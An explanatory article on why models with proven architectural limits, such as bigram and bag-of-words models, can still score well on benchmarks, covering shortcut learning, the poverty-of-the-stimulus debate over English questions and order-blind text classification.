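# Why models with known architectural limitations can still perform well on benchmark tasks

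## What an architectural limitation is and what a benchmark score shows

Machine learning models sometimes score well on tests of abilities that their design rules out. A model that discards word order can do well on a test of sentence understanding, and a model with a fixed number of processing steps can do well on problems that seem to need many more. The limitation and the high score can both be real, because the limitation restricts what the model could ever compute, while the score is an average over the particular questions on a test.

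A model here is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. It takes an input, such as a sentence or an image, and returns an output, such as a label. Its architecture, meaning what the function takes in and how its parts connect, stays fixed. Training sets the adjustable numbers by running the model on examples with known answers, measuring the error, changing the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeating this many times. For example, a model with the architecture y = ax + b can only produce straight lines, whatever values training picks for a and b. An architecture has a limitation when there is some function that no setting of the adjustable numbers can compute, or that no single setting can compute for inputs of every size.

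A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, summarizes the method: split the data into a training set and a test set, allow anything on the training set, and rank the models by their results on the test set. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of test items a model gets right. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new algorithm now depends largely on whether it beats the best earlier result on a relevant benchmark.

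Benchmark designers usually have in mind a procedure that leads to the right answers, such as parsing a sentence or multiplying two numbers. That procedure is the target rule. A cue is a feature that is easy to compute and tends to go with the right answer without determining it. The word "free" in an email is a cue for spam, though honest shops use it too. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named for, and cues are one reason this is hard to establish.

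### Cannot represent, does not learn, does not use

The sentence "this model cannot do the task" may mean that the architecture cannot represent the target rule, that training does not find the rule, or that the trained model does not use it. People often confuse these claims, which require different evidence.

Expressivity is what an architecture can represent. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) frame the question as whether any transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, can solve a given task. Some limits of expressivity take one line to prove. Suppose a model receives only the number of times each word occurs in a sentence. "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" are then the same input, so the model returns the same output for both, whatever its learned values and however much data it is trained on.

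Learnability is whether training on a finite set of examples finds a solution that the architecture could represent. For example, Altabaa and colleagues gave small transformers a graph (a set of points with links between some of them) and asked whether a particular link was present. The models failed to learn this when the training signal came only from the final answer. They could learn it when the training signal covered every link, which shows that the failure came from the training.

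Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, is a harder case. In the same experiments, transformers trained on 65,536 examples of eight-bit strings reached between 49.7% and 59.1% accuracy on the training data over five runs, where guessing gives 50%. Only 256 eight-bit strings exist, so a table with 256 rows would solve the task. Several theories correctly predict that transformers have trouble with parity, but they attribute it to limits of expressivity. Altabaa and colleagues argue that this explanation is wrong because the experiments point to optimization. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) describes the general problem. If training is a walk downhill on a surface whose height is the model's error, the surface may be too rugged for the walk to reach the lowest point, even if that point exists and the model is large enough to represent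 it.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect transformers to fail to learn parity. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random starting values almost surely has many strings on which no single bit flip changes the output. Parity has no such strings, because flipping any bit changes it, and the paper concludes that transformers cannot learn parity once the inputs are long enough. This result applies to long inputs, so it does not by itself explain the failure at eight bits.

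A trained model can hold information that doesn't reach its answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small language model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and a single edit had made each of the others invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity ranked a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, even on logical structures absent from the classifier's training. Most of the model's errors came from a misplaced cut-off between YES and NO. Its preference for YES tended to be stronger on valid conclusions, but it was above the cut-off on every item. Moving the cut-off by a constant raised accuracy to 81%, so the original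 50% did not prove that the model was incapable of the task.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, 2022) similarly found that image models that relied heavily on misleading features had often learned the relevant ones too. Retraining only the last layer made the models use them.

However, information that a researcher can read out of a network may play no part in what the network does. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent open one. The depth of nesting was readable from the internal state, but deleting the components that carried it had almost no effect on the answers. By contrast, blocking the one link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy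 on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points on the harder versions of the task. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models that act in an environment. In three cases, a model correctly stated that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction.

A claim about expressivity requires a proof, a claim about learnability requires training runs (or a theorem about training), and a claim about whether a trained model uses a rule requires intervening on the model and observing what changes. An architecture that cannot represent a rule cannot learn or use it either. But a model can fail to learn a rule that its architecture can represent, so a failure to learn parity is not evidence that the architecture cannot represent it.

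### What an impossibility theorem leaves open

An impossibility theorem about an architecture usually shows only that every model with that architecture fails on some input, or on inputs beyond some length. The argument about word counts, for example, requires just one pair of sentences. Theorems about transformers mostly concern a single model of fixed size on inputs of every length. Altabaa and colleagues point out that, for any one length, a large enough model may succeed by memorizing a lookup table. A benchmark has finitely many items, so its inputs have a maximum length.

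Accuracy, for its part, is an average. Let F be the set of functions that the architecture can compute, and let D be the distribution from which the test items come. The best accuracy open to the architecture is

$$1 - \min_{f \in F} \; \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\, f(x) \neq \mathrm{rule}(x) \,]$$

Each function f in F has some probability of disagreeing with the target rule on a random test item. The best accuracy any f can achieve is 1 minus the smallest of these probabilities. An impossibility theorem proves that every f disagrees with the rule on some input, but the effect on accuracy depends on how much probability D puts on such inputs. The smallest probability of disagreement can therefore be positive but small. If the disagreements occur only on inputs longer than any on the test, this minimum may be zero, and a model that provably cannot follow the rule in general could still get a perfect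 score.

Suppose the word-count model takes a test of 1,000 sentences, with a yes-or-no question about each. Twenty of the sentences form ten pairs like the one about John and the girl, with the same words and opposite answers. The model has to give both sentences in a pair the same answer, so it gets exactly one of them right. Suppose also that no two of the other 980 sentences have the same word counts. Then some function of the counts gets all of those right, and the ceiling is 990 out of 1,000, or 99%. On a test made entirely of such pairs, the same architecture with the same proven limitation has a ceiling of 50%.

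The formula gives a ceiling on the score of a model without the rule, and training may well leave the model below it. But such a model could in principle reach any score up to the ceiling. If order-blind models can reach 99% on a benchmark, another model's score of 97% is very little evidence of whether it uses word order.

### The same 90% from a cue and from a rule

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, a certain cue points to the same answer as the target rule on 900 questions and to a wrong answer on the other 100. One model always follows the cue. Another applies the rule but makes errors at random on 10% of questions.

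| | 900 questions where cue and rule agree | 100 questions where they disagree | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the cue | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Model that follows the rule, with slips | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The overall score does not distinguish the two, because different accuracies on the two groups of questions can give the same total. The score is a weighted sum, 0.9a + 0.1b, where a and b are those accuracies. A model with 95% on the larger group and 45% on the smaller would also score 90%. If the cue held on 990 questions instead of 900, the model that uses it would score 99% and rank above a model that follows the rule but errs on 3% of questions.

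Scoring the two groups of questions separately shows whether a model follows the cue or the rule. On ten questions where the cue and the rule disagree, a model that follows the rule but slips 10% of the time would get all ten wrong about once in ten billion tries. The hard part is thinking of the cue in the first place. A list of right and wrong answers doesn't show which 100 questions are the ones where the cue and the rule disagree, and if they agree on the whole test, no analysis of the answers will reveal which one the model followed.

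### Shortcut learning

A decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions, such as those of the real world, is usually called a shortcut, a term that goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The paper sorts the rules a model might follow into nested sets. Only some rules fit the training data. Only some of those also work on new items from the same source, which is an in-distribution test, and fewer still work on items that differ systematically from the training data, which is an out-of-distribution test. A shortcut passes the in-distribution test but fails the out-of-distribution one, whereas the rule the designers intended passes both.

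Their demonstration used pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A plain three-layer network learned to sort them and did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than guessing. It had learned to sort by position, which worked as well on the original layout as sorting by shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller. *Shortcuts*, an essay in The Gradient by members of the same group, concludes that nothing in the training set-up favoured shape over other cues. People expect the network to use shape because they do so themselves.

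Geirhos and colleagues collected examples from beyond toy problems. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others. Animals can also succeed by using an unintended cue. Rats in one experiment seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. They were smelling the paint, and could no longer do the task once the experimenters controlled for odour.

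Geirhos and colleagues list architecture as one of four factors that determine which solutions a model learns, along with the training data, the measure of error and the training algorithm. They also note that architecture can rule out a shortcut: a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have learned to classify the stars and moons by position. Architecture can also rule out the target rule. This differs from the stars and moons example, where the problem was which of several workable rules the training picked. If the target rule lies outside F, a high score has to come from something else.

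Larger datasets have not solved the problem of shortcuts. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) studies traces of JPEG compression, mostly invisible to people, that correlate with the labels in large general-purpose image collections and can interfere with the large models trained on them. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a more formal definition of shortcut learning. It splits a model's input into a core part and a spurious part, and defines shortcut learning as reliance on the spurious part, which provides information about the answer that the core part lacks during training but provides none in deployment. Read strictly, this definition excludes the stars and moons example, because shape alone determines whether a picture shows a star, so position adds no information even in training. The definition suits problems in which the right features still leave some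 doubt about the answer. The 2020 definition is more useful where a rule determines every answer, as in arithmetic.

### Compositional structure

Many of the rules that architectures exclude concern how parts combine. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) gave the classic statement of this idea in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which discusses whether neural networks could serve as models of the mind. On their account, a representation has compositional structure if it has meaningful parts and the meaning of the whole depends on what the parts mean and how they fit together. They also required that mental processes respond to this structure. A reasoner that meets this requirement can infer P from any statement of the form "P and Q", however long and complicated P is. A network in which a node labeled "A and B" is connected to a node labeled "A" can make the same inference, but the first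 node has no parts corresponding to those in its label, and the network would need a separate connection for the next such pair. As evidence that people reason in the structured way, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that linguistic abilities are connected, so that any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They called this systematicity. They also concluded that the mind is not a neural network, except perhaps at the level of its hardware. That conclusion is much more contentious, and the definition of compositional structure does not depend on it.

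Machine learning researchers have since turned the idea into tests. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2024) describes two that are especially common. A test of systematicity uses new combinations of familiar parts, such as "red car" for a model trained on "red" and "car" separately. A test of productivity uses longer expressions than any in training, such as "A and B and C" after "A and B". Both are meant to detect what Fodor and Pylyshyn compared to learning a language from an enormous phrase book. Somebody who has memorized the book would get full marks on a test that takes all its sentences from it, but may have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat if the book only has "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat".

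## A model of word pairs that picks out correct English questions

A bigram model is a table of how often each word follows each other word in some body of text. It scores a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its adjacent word pairs, so sentences made of common pairs score higher than sentences made of rare ones. In 2005 two psychologists tested such a model on a kind of English question that many linguists thought nobody could learn to form correctly without some prior knowledge of grammar, and the model picked the correct version 96% of the time.

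The model cannot represent phrases or clauses, because the probability it gives to a word depends only on the word before. Four sentences show what this rules out (an asterisk marks the ungrammatical ones):

- The boy who plays the drum wants a cookie.
- *The boy who plays the drum want a cookie.
- Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?
- *Does the boy who plays the drum wants a cookie?

The correct verb form depends on whether the sentence opens with "does", seven words earlier. In both the statements and the questions, the two versions differ only in two word pairs, which are "drum wants" and "wants a" in one version and "drum want" and "want a" in the other. A bigram model that scores "wants" above "want" in the statement must therefore do the same in the question. Whatever text it learns from, it can get at most one of the two choices right, so it can score at most 50% on a test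 made of such sentences.

### Why these questions seemed to need phrase structure

English speakers turn "The man is hungry" into a question by moving the auxiliary verb "is" to the front. "The man who is hungry is ordering dinner" has two auxiliaries, the first inside the relative clause "who is hungry". Moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Is the man who hungry is ordering dinner?" The correct rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, so anyone applying it has to treat "the man who is hungry" as a unit. Linguists call such a rule structure-dependent. The two rules give the same result on simple questions, so moving the first auxiliary works for nearly everything a small child hears.

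Noam Chomsky made these questions the standard example in the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Children hear sentences that fit both rules and hardly any that fit only one, yet they settle on the structure-dependent rule. According to the argument, they must therefore be born with some knowledge of grammar. In *Meaningful questions*, Fitz and Chang (2017) cite a search of about three million utterances from recorded conversations with children up to the age of five, which found only one question that could distinguish the rules. They also describe a 1987 experiment in which children between three and four and a half never left out the relative clause's auxiliary, the error they would have made if they had moved the first auxiliary.

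Both premises are open to dispute. Other researchers found that at least five of the first 500 questions in a collection of Wall Street Journal text distinguish the rules, though newspaper text differs from the speech toddlers hear. In the 1987 experiment, 62% of the responses contained errors of other kinds, such as "*Is the boy who is jumping is happy?" In a later experiment with different auxiliaries, children did make the error that was absent in 1987.

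### The 96% result

In *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus*, Reali and Christiansen (2005) disputed the premise that the input is too poor. They trained their model on transcribed speech from mothers to children aged between 13 and 21 months. Most of the 10,705 utterances were short and simple, and none were yes/no questions with a relative clause in the subject, so the model could learn about such questions only from other sentences.

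The model was tested on 100 pairs of new questions. The correct version always had the form "Is [somebody] who/that is A B?", and the incorrect one "Is [somebody] who/that A is B?" One pair was "Is the lady who is there eating?" and "*Is the lady who there is eating?" The version to which the model assigned the higher probability counted as its choice.

Most of the word pairs in the test sentences never occur in so small a training text, and a probability of zero for any of them would make the whole product zero. Reali and Christiansen therefore averaged the frequency of the pair with the frequency of its second word:

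$$P(w_i \mid w_{i-1}) = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{c(w_{i-1}w_i)}{c(w_{i-1})} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{c(w_i)}{N}$$

Here c is the number of times a word or pair occurs in the training text, and N is the total number of words. If a pair never occurs, the first term is zero and only the second word's frequency contributes.

The bigram model chose the correct question in 96 of the 100 pairs. A trigram model, which looks at the two preceding words, did equally well. *Reappraising Poverty of Stimulus Argument*, an earlier conference paper by the same two researchers, reported 95% for bigrams and 92% for trigrams. The researchers also trained ten small neural networks to predict the next word's part of speech, and found that these also tended to favor the correct questions.

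Reali and Christiansen concluded that speech to children contains enough indirect statistical evidence to tell the two forms apart, and that the assumptions behind the poverty argument may need reappraisal. It was plausible that children might use such evidence, because eight-month-old babies are sensitive to a similar statistic, how often one syllable follows another. But the conference paper left open whether children could use such evidence to learn grammar.

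The model's limitation doesn't lower its score on this test. Every correct question contains "who is" or "that is", and the incorrect version has some other word after "who" or "that". A bigram table that makes "is" very likely after those two words, and everything else very unlikely, would score 100%. A model only has to detect that the relative clause is missing its verb. It doesn't have to know which auxiliary belongs at the front, because both auxiliaries are "is" and both versions begin with it.

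### Which word pairs decide the choice

Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, worked out where the 96% came from. The two questions about the lady share the pairs "is the", "the lady" and "lady who", which cancel out. That leaves three pairs on each side, and they can be lined up by their second word:

| Second word | Correct question | Incorrect question |
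|---|---|---|
| is | who is | there is |
| there | is there | who there |
| eating | there eating | is eating |

Within each row, the second half of the formula is the same on both sides, so if neither pair occurs in the training text, the row is a tie and has no effect. This is common because only 32% of the word pairs in the test sentences occurred in the training text. "Is there" would help the correct question if it occurred, and "is eating" would help the incorrect one. In the first row, "who is" did occur, and "is" followed "who" about a quarter of the time. For "there is" to score higher, "is" would have to follow "there" more often than that.

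Kam and colleagues give the figures for a similar pair, "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" and "*Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" Two of the three rows are ties because none of their word pairs occurs in the training text. The remaining row compares "who is" with "crying is". "Is" followed 12 of the 47 uses of "who", which contributes 0.128, and the overall frequency of "is" adds 0.007, totaling 0.135. "Crying is" never occurred, so it gets only the 0.007. The correct question is therefore about 19 times as probable as the incorrect one, entirely because of "who is".

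When Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own test sentences and a nearly identical training text, the model got 87% right. They traced 80 of its 87 correct choices to the word pairs "who is" or "that is".

They then checked where those two pairs came from in the training text. It had only 19 relative clauses with a relative pronoun such as "who" or "that", and none of them contained "who is" or "that is". All 12 cases of "who is" were in questions like "Who is in there?", and all 23 cases of "that is" were in sentences like "That is a rose." The model did well on relative clauses because English happens to use "who" and "that" as relative pronouns as well as for asking and pointing.

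### Other sentences and another language

If this explanation is right, the score should fall sharply without the coincidence. Kam and colleagues first relabeled every relative pronoun in the training text and the test as "who-rel" or "that-rel", so that relative pronouns no longer looked like any other word, as in Finnish, Hebrew or Yoruba. In another version, they replaced the relative pronouns with "the", because some languages, such as German, use the same words for relative pronouns and "the".

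They also tested other types of question in ordinary English. In "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?", the wagon is the object of the relative clause, so the word before "is" can be almost any noun. In "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?", the relative clause has an ordinary verb in place of "is". They also trained a model on 21,557 utterances spoken to Dutch children. Dutch moves the main verb to the front, as in "Wil de baby die op de nieuwe stoel zit een koekje?" (literally "Wants the baby that on the new chair sits a cookie?").

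| Test | Pairs | Correct | Incorrect | Tied | Correct if ties are split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original type of question | 100 | 87% | 13% | 0% | 87% |
| Relative pronouns relabeled | 100 | 18% | 36% | 46% | 41% |
| Relative pronouns replaced by "the" | 100 | 18% | 37% | 45% | 40.5% |
| "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?" | 100 | 35% | 15% | 50% | 60% |
| "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?" | 100 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 49% |
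| Dutch | 40 | 32.5% | 55% | 12.5% | 39% |

Kam and colleagues count ties as failures, which makes some of the scores look worse than guessing when they are not. With ties split evenly, as in the last column, the model scores 60% on the wagon questions. It chose correctly in 35 of the 50 wagon pairs where it made a choice, so the word pairs probably held some useful information, though far less than in the original test. The model does no better than chance in any of the other new conditions.

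Kam and colleagues accept that more text or a more powerful statistical learner might succeed, and they do not conclude that the poverty argument is sound. They also consider whether the double use of "who" and "that" helps children, who might carry over what they know about one use to the other. But a child who did this should also accept things like "*Hug the boy this is crying", and Kam and colleagues know of no evidence that children do, or that languages without the overlap are harder to learn. Their earlier abstract, *Statistics vs. UG in language acquisition* (2005), illustrates how poorly bigram scores track grammar in general. The measure ranks "*Scared you want to the doggie" above "She can hear what we're saying."

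Berwick, Pietroski, Chomsky and colleagues (2011) extended the relabeling test to Reali and Christiansen's own sentences in *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited*. The bigram score fell from 96% to 69%, with 15% ties. This is a much smaller drop than Kam and colleagues found, and the model still scored well above chance, so "who is" cannot fully explain its success on the original sentences. Berwick and colleagues attributed the smaller drop to those sentences being simpler, often ending in a single adjective such as "happy".

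The trigram model fell from 95% in the replication to 74%. Its original success gave little independent support to the bigram result, because only one three-word sequence in all the test sentences occurred in the training text. For every other sequence, the trigram model had to fall back on the frequencies of pairs and single words.

Berwick and colleagues also object that a bigram model assigns no meanings to sentences. The original argument was about how people come to know which meanings a sentence can have. For example, English speakers know that "Can eagles that fly eat?" means "Are eagles that fly able to eat?" and cannot mean "Do eagles that can fly eat?" The model's score, however high, has no direct bearing on how they come to know this.

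### How defenders of statistical learning responded

Later defenses of statistical learning mostly accepted the criticism of bigrams and proposed better learners. In *Statistical Learning of Complex Questions*, Fitz built one that still has no phrases or clauses. It tracks how often one word directly follows another and how often one word comes before another at any distance in the same sentence. The learner received the unordered words of a question, as a rough stand-in for what a speaker wants to say, and had to put them in order.

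Fitz trained the model on 20,000 sentences of an artificial, English-like language, with no questions of the kind in the test. It produced a correct question 91% of the time, and none of its errors came from moving the first auxiliary. On questions like "Is a cat that a boy is chasing jumping?" it got 71% right, while bigram and trigram models got none right. So word-order statistics can do more than Kam and colleagues' results might suggest. But a small formal grammar generated the training sentences, which makes them much tidier than real speech to toddlers, and the model was given the words to use in advance.

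Fitz and Chang agree that the bigram result may reflect an accident of English. Their own model is a neural network that learns to express messages already divided into propositions, such as that a boy is jumping and that he is happy. The network learned to produce the questions without having seen examples. Fitz and Chang take this as evidence that children need no innate rules of syntax if their thoughts have this kind of structure before they can put them into words. If they are right, Chomsky's conclusion about innate syntax fails, but word statistics alone don't explain how children learn to form these questions.

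More powerful networks have not supported the claim about words alone either, at least when trained on about as much text as a child hears. Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, trained two kinds of neural network, LSTMs (which read a text one word at a time and keep a running memory) and transformers, on text from a 9.6-million-word collection of speech to children. They also made the test harder by offering six versions of each question instead of two. They formed these by putting either auxiliary at the front and then deleting the first one, the main one or neither from its original place. For "The dog who has seen a boy did try", the correct choice is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?"

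Both kinds of network most often chose the version "*Has the dog who has seen a boy try?" The correct type was their second-rarest choice. In that most frequent version, the relative clause is intact and only the opening word is wrong. Reali and Christiansen's test had no item like this, so a model that made this error could have done very well on it.

### Longer windows and larger grammar tests

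An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, and the simplest useful one is the bigram model, which uses only the previous word. Researchers now often use 5-gram models, which predict each word from the previous four, as a baseline on grammar tests. A longer window extends the limit but doesn't remove it, because a relative clause can always be longer than the window.

The best-known test of this kind is BLiMP, from 2020. According to *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026), it has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs covering 12 grammatical phenomena, and a model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. This is Reali and Christiansen's method on a larger scale. *BLiMPPI* (2026) applies the method across many languages to polarity items, words like "ever" that need a negation or something similar elsewhere in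 the sentence. Its 5-gram models average 63.2%, compared with 50% for guessing, and score between 50% and 65% in most languages.

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, returned to the questions with relative clauses, this time with two different auxiliaries. Their test pairs the correct question "Will the man who did read the book leave?" with an incorrect version that moves "did" to the front instead. They trained models on 100 million words of transcribed speech and simple writing, meant to represent the amount of language a learner encounters up to early adolescence.

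The 5-gram model scored 47% on the type of relative clause that Reali and Christiansen had used, and 62% and 63% on two other types, for an average of 57.5%. A small transformer trained on the same text averaged 52% and an LSTM 45%, so ranking the models by score would put the 5-gram model first. The transformer's architecture does not explain its low score, because GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with the same architecture and far more training text, averaged 79%. GPT-5.4, when asked directly which sentence was grammatical, scored between 97% and 100% on the three types.

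The 5-gram model's results on other constructions varied widely. One set of 500 pairs included "What did the girl see that he likes?" and "*What did the girl see whether he likes?", which differ by one word in the middle. After training on one 50-million-word text, the 5-gram model got all 500 pairs right, compared with 86% for a transformer. The same 5-gram model scored 5.8% on pairs like "When do you wanna laugh?" and "*Who do you wanna laugh?" Yang and colleagues also trained it on a version of the text without direct examples of the tested constructions, which had made up less than 0.3% of the sentences. Its score on the first set fell to 75%, and its score on the "wanna" pairs rose to 74.6%.

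## Text classifiers that ignore word order

A bag-of-words model receives only word counts, so it cannot tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". It has even less information than a bigram model, which has the pairs of neighboring words. Bag-of-words models have nevertheless performed nearly as well as order-sensitive ones on many tests of text classification, in which a model assigns each text a label, such as its topic or whether a review is favorable.

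*Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (Bucher and Martini, 2024) describes the usual format as a spreadsheet with a row for each document, a column for each word and a count in each cell. Many systems apply TF-IDF weighting, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in the document but rare elsewhere. Others replace each word with a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words of similar meaning, and average the vectors. The average is the same whatever order the words are in, so this method also ignores word order.

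### Adding up word weights

The simplest sentiment classifier has one weight per word. It adds the weights of the words in a sentence and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. Suppose training has produced +2 for "good", −2 for "bad", −3 for "not" and 0 for everything else:

| Sentence | Total | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This movie was good | 2 | positive | yes |
| This movie was bad | −2 | negative | yes |
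| This movie was not good | −1 | negative | yes |
| This movie was not bad | −5 | negative | no |

Other weights would not help. Let g, b and n be the weights of "good", "bad" and "not", and let c be the total for "this movie was". Getting all four sentences right requires

$$g + c > 0, \quad b + n + c > 0, \quad b + c < 0, \quad g + n + c < 0$$

Adding the conditions for the two favorable sentences gives g + b + n + 2c > 0, but adding the conditions for the two unfavorable ones gives g + b + n + 2c < 0, a contradiction.

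But this error comes from the adding, not from ignoring word order. Each of the four sentences contains a different set of words, so a network that passes the word counts through further layers could label them all correctly. No model that ignores word order can correctly label both "The acting was good, not bad" and "The acting was bad, not good", because they have the same words and opposite labels.

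### How close the scores came

Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification*, built an order-blind model with further layers, which they called a deep averaging network. It averages the vectors v of the n words in a text and transforms the result several times:

$$z_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i, \qquad z_k = f(W_k z_{k-1} + b_k)$$

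Training sets the numbers in each W and b, while f is a fixed nonlinear function. The last z determines the label. Replacing "awesome" with "the worst" in a sentence about a film's performances barely changes the average, but Iyyer and colleagues found that each layer magnified the difference.

They compared the network with order-sensitive models on sentences from movie reviews:

| Model | Uses word order | Positive or negative | Finer grades of sentiment |
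|---|---|---|---|
| Average with no further layers | no | 83.6% | 43.6% |
| Deep averaging network | no | 86.3% | 47.7% |
| Deep recursive network | yes | 86.6% | 49.8% |
| Tree-LSTM | yes | 86.9% | 50.6% |
| Convolutional network | yes | 88.1% | 47.4% |

The recursive network and the Tree-LSTM combine words step by step, following the sentence's grammatical structure, and the convolutional network processes short runs of words. The best of them beat the deep averaging network by 1.8 points on the two-way task and 2.9 on the finer-grained one. One pass through the training data took 136 seconds for the averaging network and 2,452 seconds for the convolutional one.

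Iyyer and colleagues then collected 92 sentences containing both a negation and the word "but", where word order should matter more than usual. On the finer scale, the averaging network classified 53.3% correctly and the deep recursive network 51.1%. Both networks tended to label sentences containing a negation as negative, including "the movie was not bad". On the 48 favorable sentences, the averaging network scored 37.5% and the recursive network 41.7%, a difference of two sentences. The recursive architecture can represent the effect of "not" on "bad", but after training it made nearly the same mistakes as the averaging network, which ignores word order.

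Ignoring word order can be an advantage. On trivia questions about history, the averaging network scored 71.8%, against 73.7% for a network that follows grammatical structure. When Iyyer and colleagues added sentences from Wikipedia to the training data, the averaging network's score rose to 77.1% and the other's to only 73.9%. They suggest that the second network gained less because the grammar of Wikipedia differs from that of quiz questions, which are full of phrases like "Identify this British author".

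Hill, Cho and Korhonen (2016), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Sentences from Unlabelled Data*, compared many ways of turning a sentence into a single vector. They trained a simple classifier on the vectors for each of six tasks, such as judging product reviews or deciding what type of answer a question calls for. Models that use word order averaged 76.3 across the tasks, and models that ignore it averaged 76.6.

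Those averages mix models with different training data, so matched pairs are more informative. Hill and colleagues trained order-blind and order-sensitive versions of a model to predict a word's vector from its dictionary definition. When both started from pretrained word vectors, the order-blind version had higher accuracy on all six tasks. Without pretrained vectors, it scored higher on four, tied on one and scored lower on one. The order-sensitive version could have learned to ignore order, so its lower scores reflect what it learned in training and don't show that order information is harmful.

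Hill and colleagues also measured how well the distance between two sentence vectors matched people's ratings of how related the sentences were. The models that ignore word order did better, with an average correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.42 for the models that use it. Part of the reason may be that several of the order-sensitive models were trained to produce vectors for another network to use, so distance alone may not capture what the vectors encode.

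### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Models that use word order have since improved a great deal, mostly through pretraining on huge amounts of text. *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025) compared classical classifiers that use TF-IDF weights with fine-tuned language models, which are pretrained models trained further on the task at hand. The comparison covered 22 datasets and used macro-F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms for each label and averages over the labels. A perfect score is 100.

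| Dataset | Task | Best classical model | Llama 3.1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOS-5736 | topic of a scientific paper | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| 20NG | topic of an online post | 89.8 | 90.4 |
| AGNews | topic of a news story | 91.8 | 95.7 |
| yelp_reviews | sentiment of a long review | 94.9 | 99.4 |
| SST2 | sentiment of a single sentence | 79.1 | 96.5 |
| TREC | type of question | 68.8 | 96.1 |

The gap is negligible on some topic datasets and very large on short texts, where there are few words to count. Word order does not explain all of the gap, because the language model also starts with far more information about what words mean. Iyyer and colleagues' averaging network, which ignores order but uses pretrained word vectors, reached 85.7% on a version of SST2 when trained only on whole sentences. The two figures come from different measures and data splits, but they suggest that better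 word vectors alone could close much of the 17-point gap.

*Baszta* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Polish text, compares a simple linear model with a fine-tuned transformer. On data like the training data, the linear model scored 0.868 and the transformer 0.911. On text from another source, they scored 0.462 and 0.496. The transformer kept its small lead, but its score fell by about as much as the linear model's. The linear model captured some word order, since it also counted word pairs and short strings of characters, but it could not represent sentence structure.

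### Why the words are usually enough

Let B be the bag of words in a text and Y its correct label. An order-blind model can do no better than to give each bag the label that texts with those words most often have, so the ceiling on its accuracy is

$$\sum_{b} P(B = b)\,\max_{y} P(Y = y \mid B = b)$$

The highest accuracy that a classifier can reach without using word order is below 100% only if texts with the same words can have different labels. An article that contains "goalkeeper", "penalty" and "offside" is about football regardless of the order of its words. Sentiment depends more on order, but reviewers don't often write sentences that would reverse their verdict if rearranged.

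The formula is hard to apply directly because almost every bag of more than a few words occurs only once in any dataset. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to avoid this problem. If a procedure can recover the original order from the words alone, the order adds no information, and anything a model can do with the ordered text can also be done from the bag.

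Their procedure starts with the words in random order. It cuts the sequence into a few pieces, rearranges them, and keeps the new order if GPT-2 gives it a higher probability. It repeats this until a long run of attempts brings no improvement. For very short stretches, they could check every possible order instead. With the earlier text fixed, GPT-2 ranked the true order of the last seven tokens (words or pieces of words) first among all 5,040 possibilities 83% of the time.

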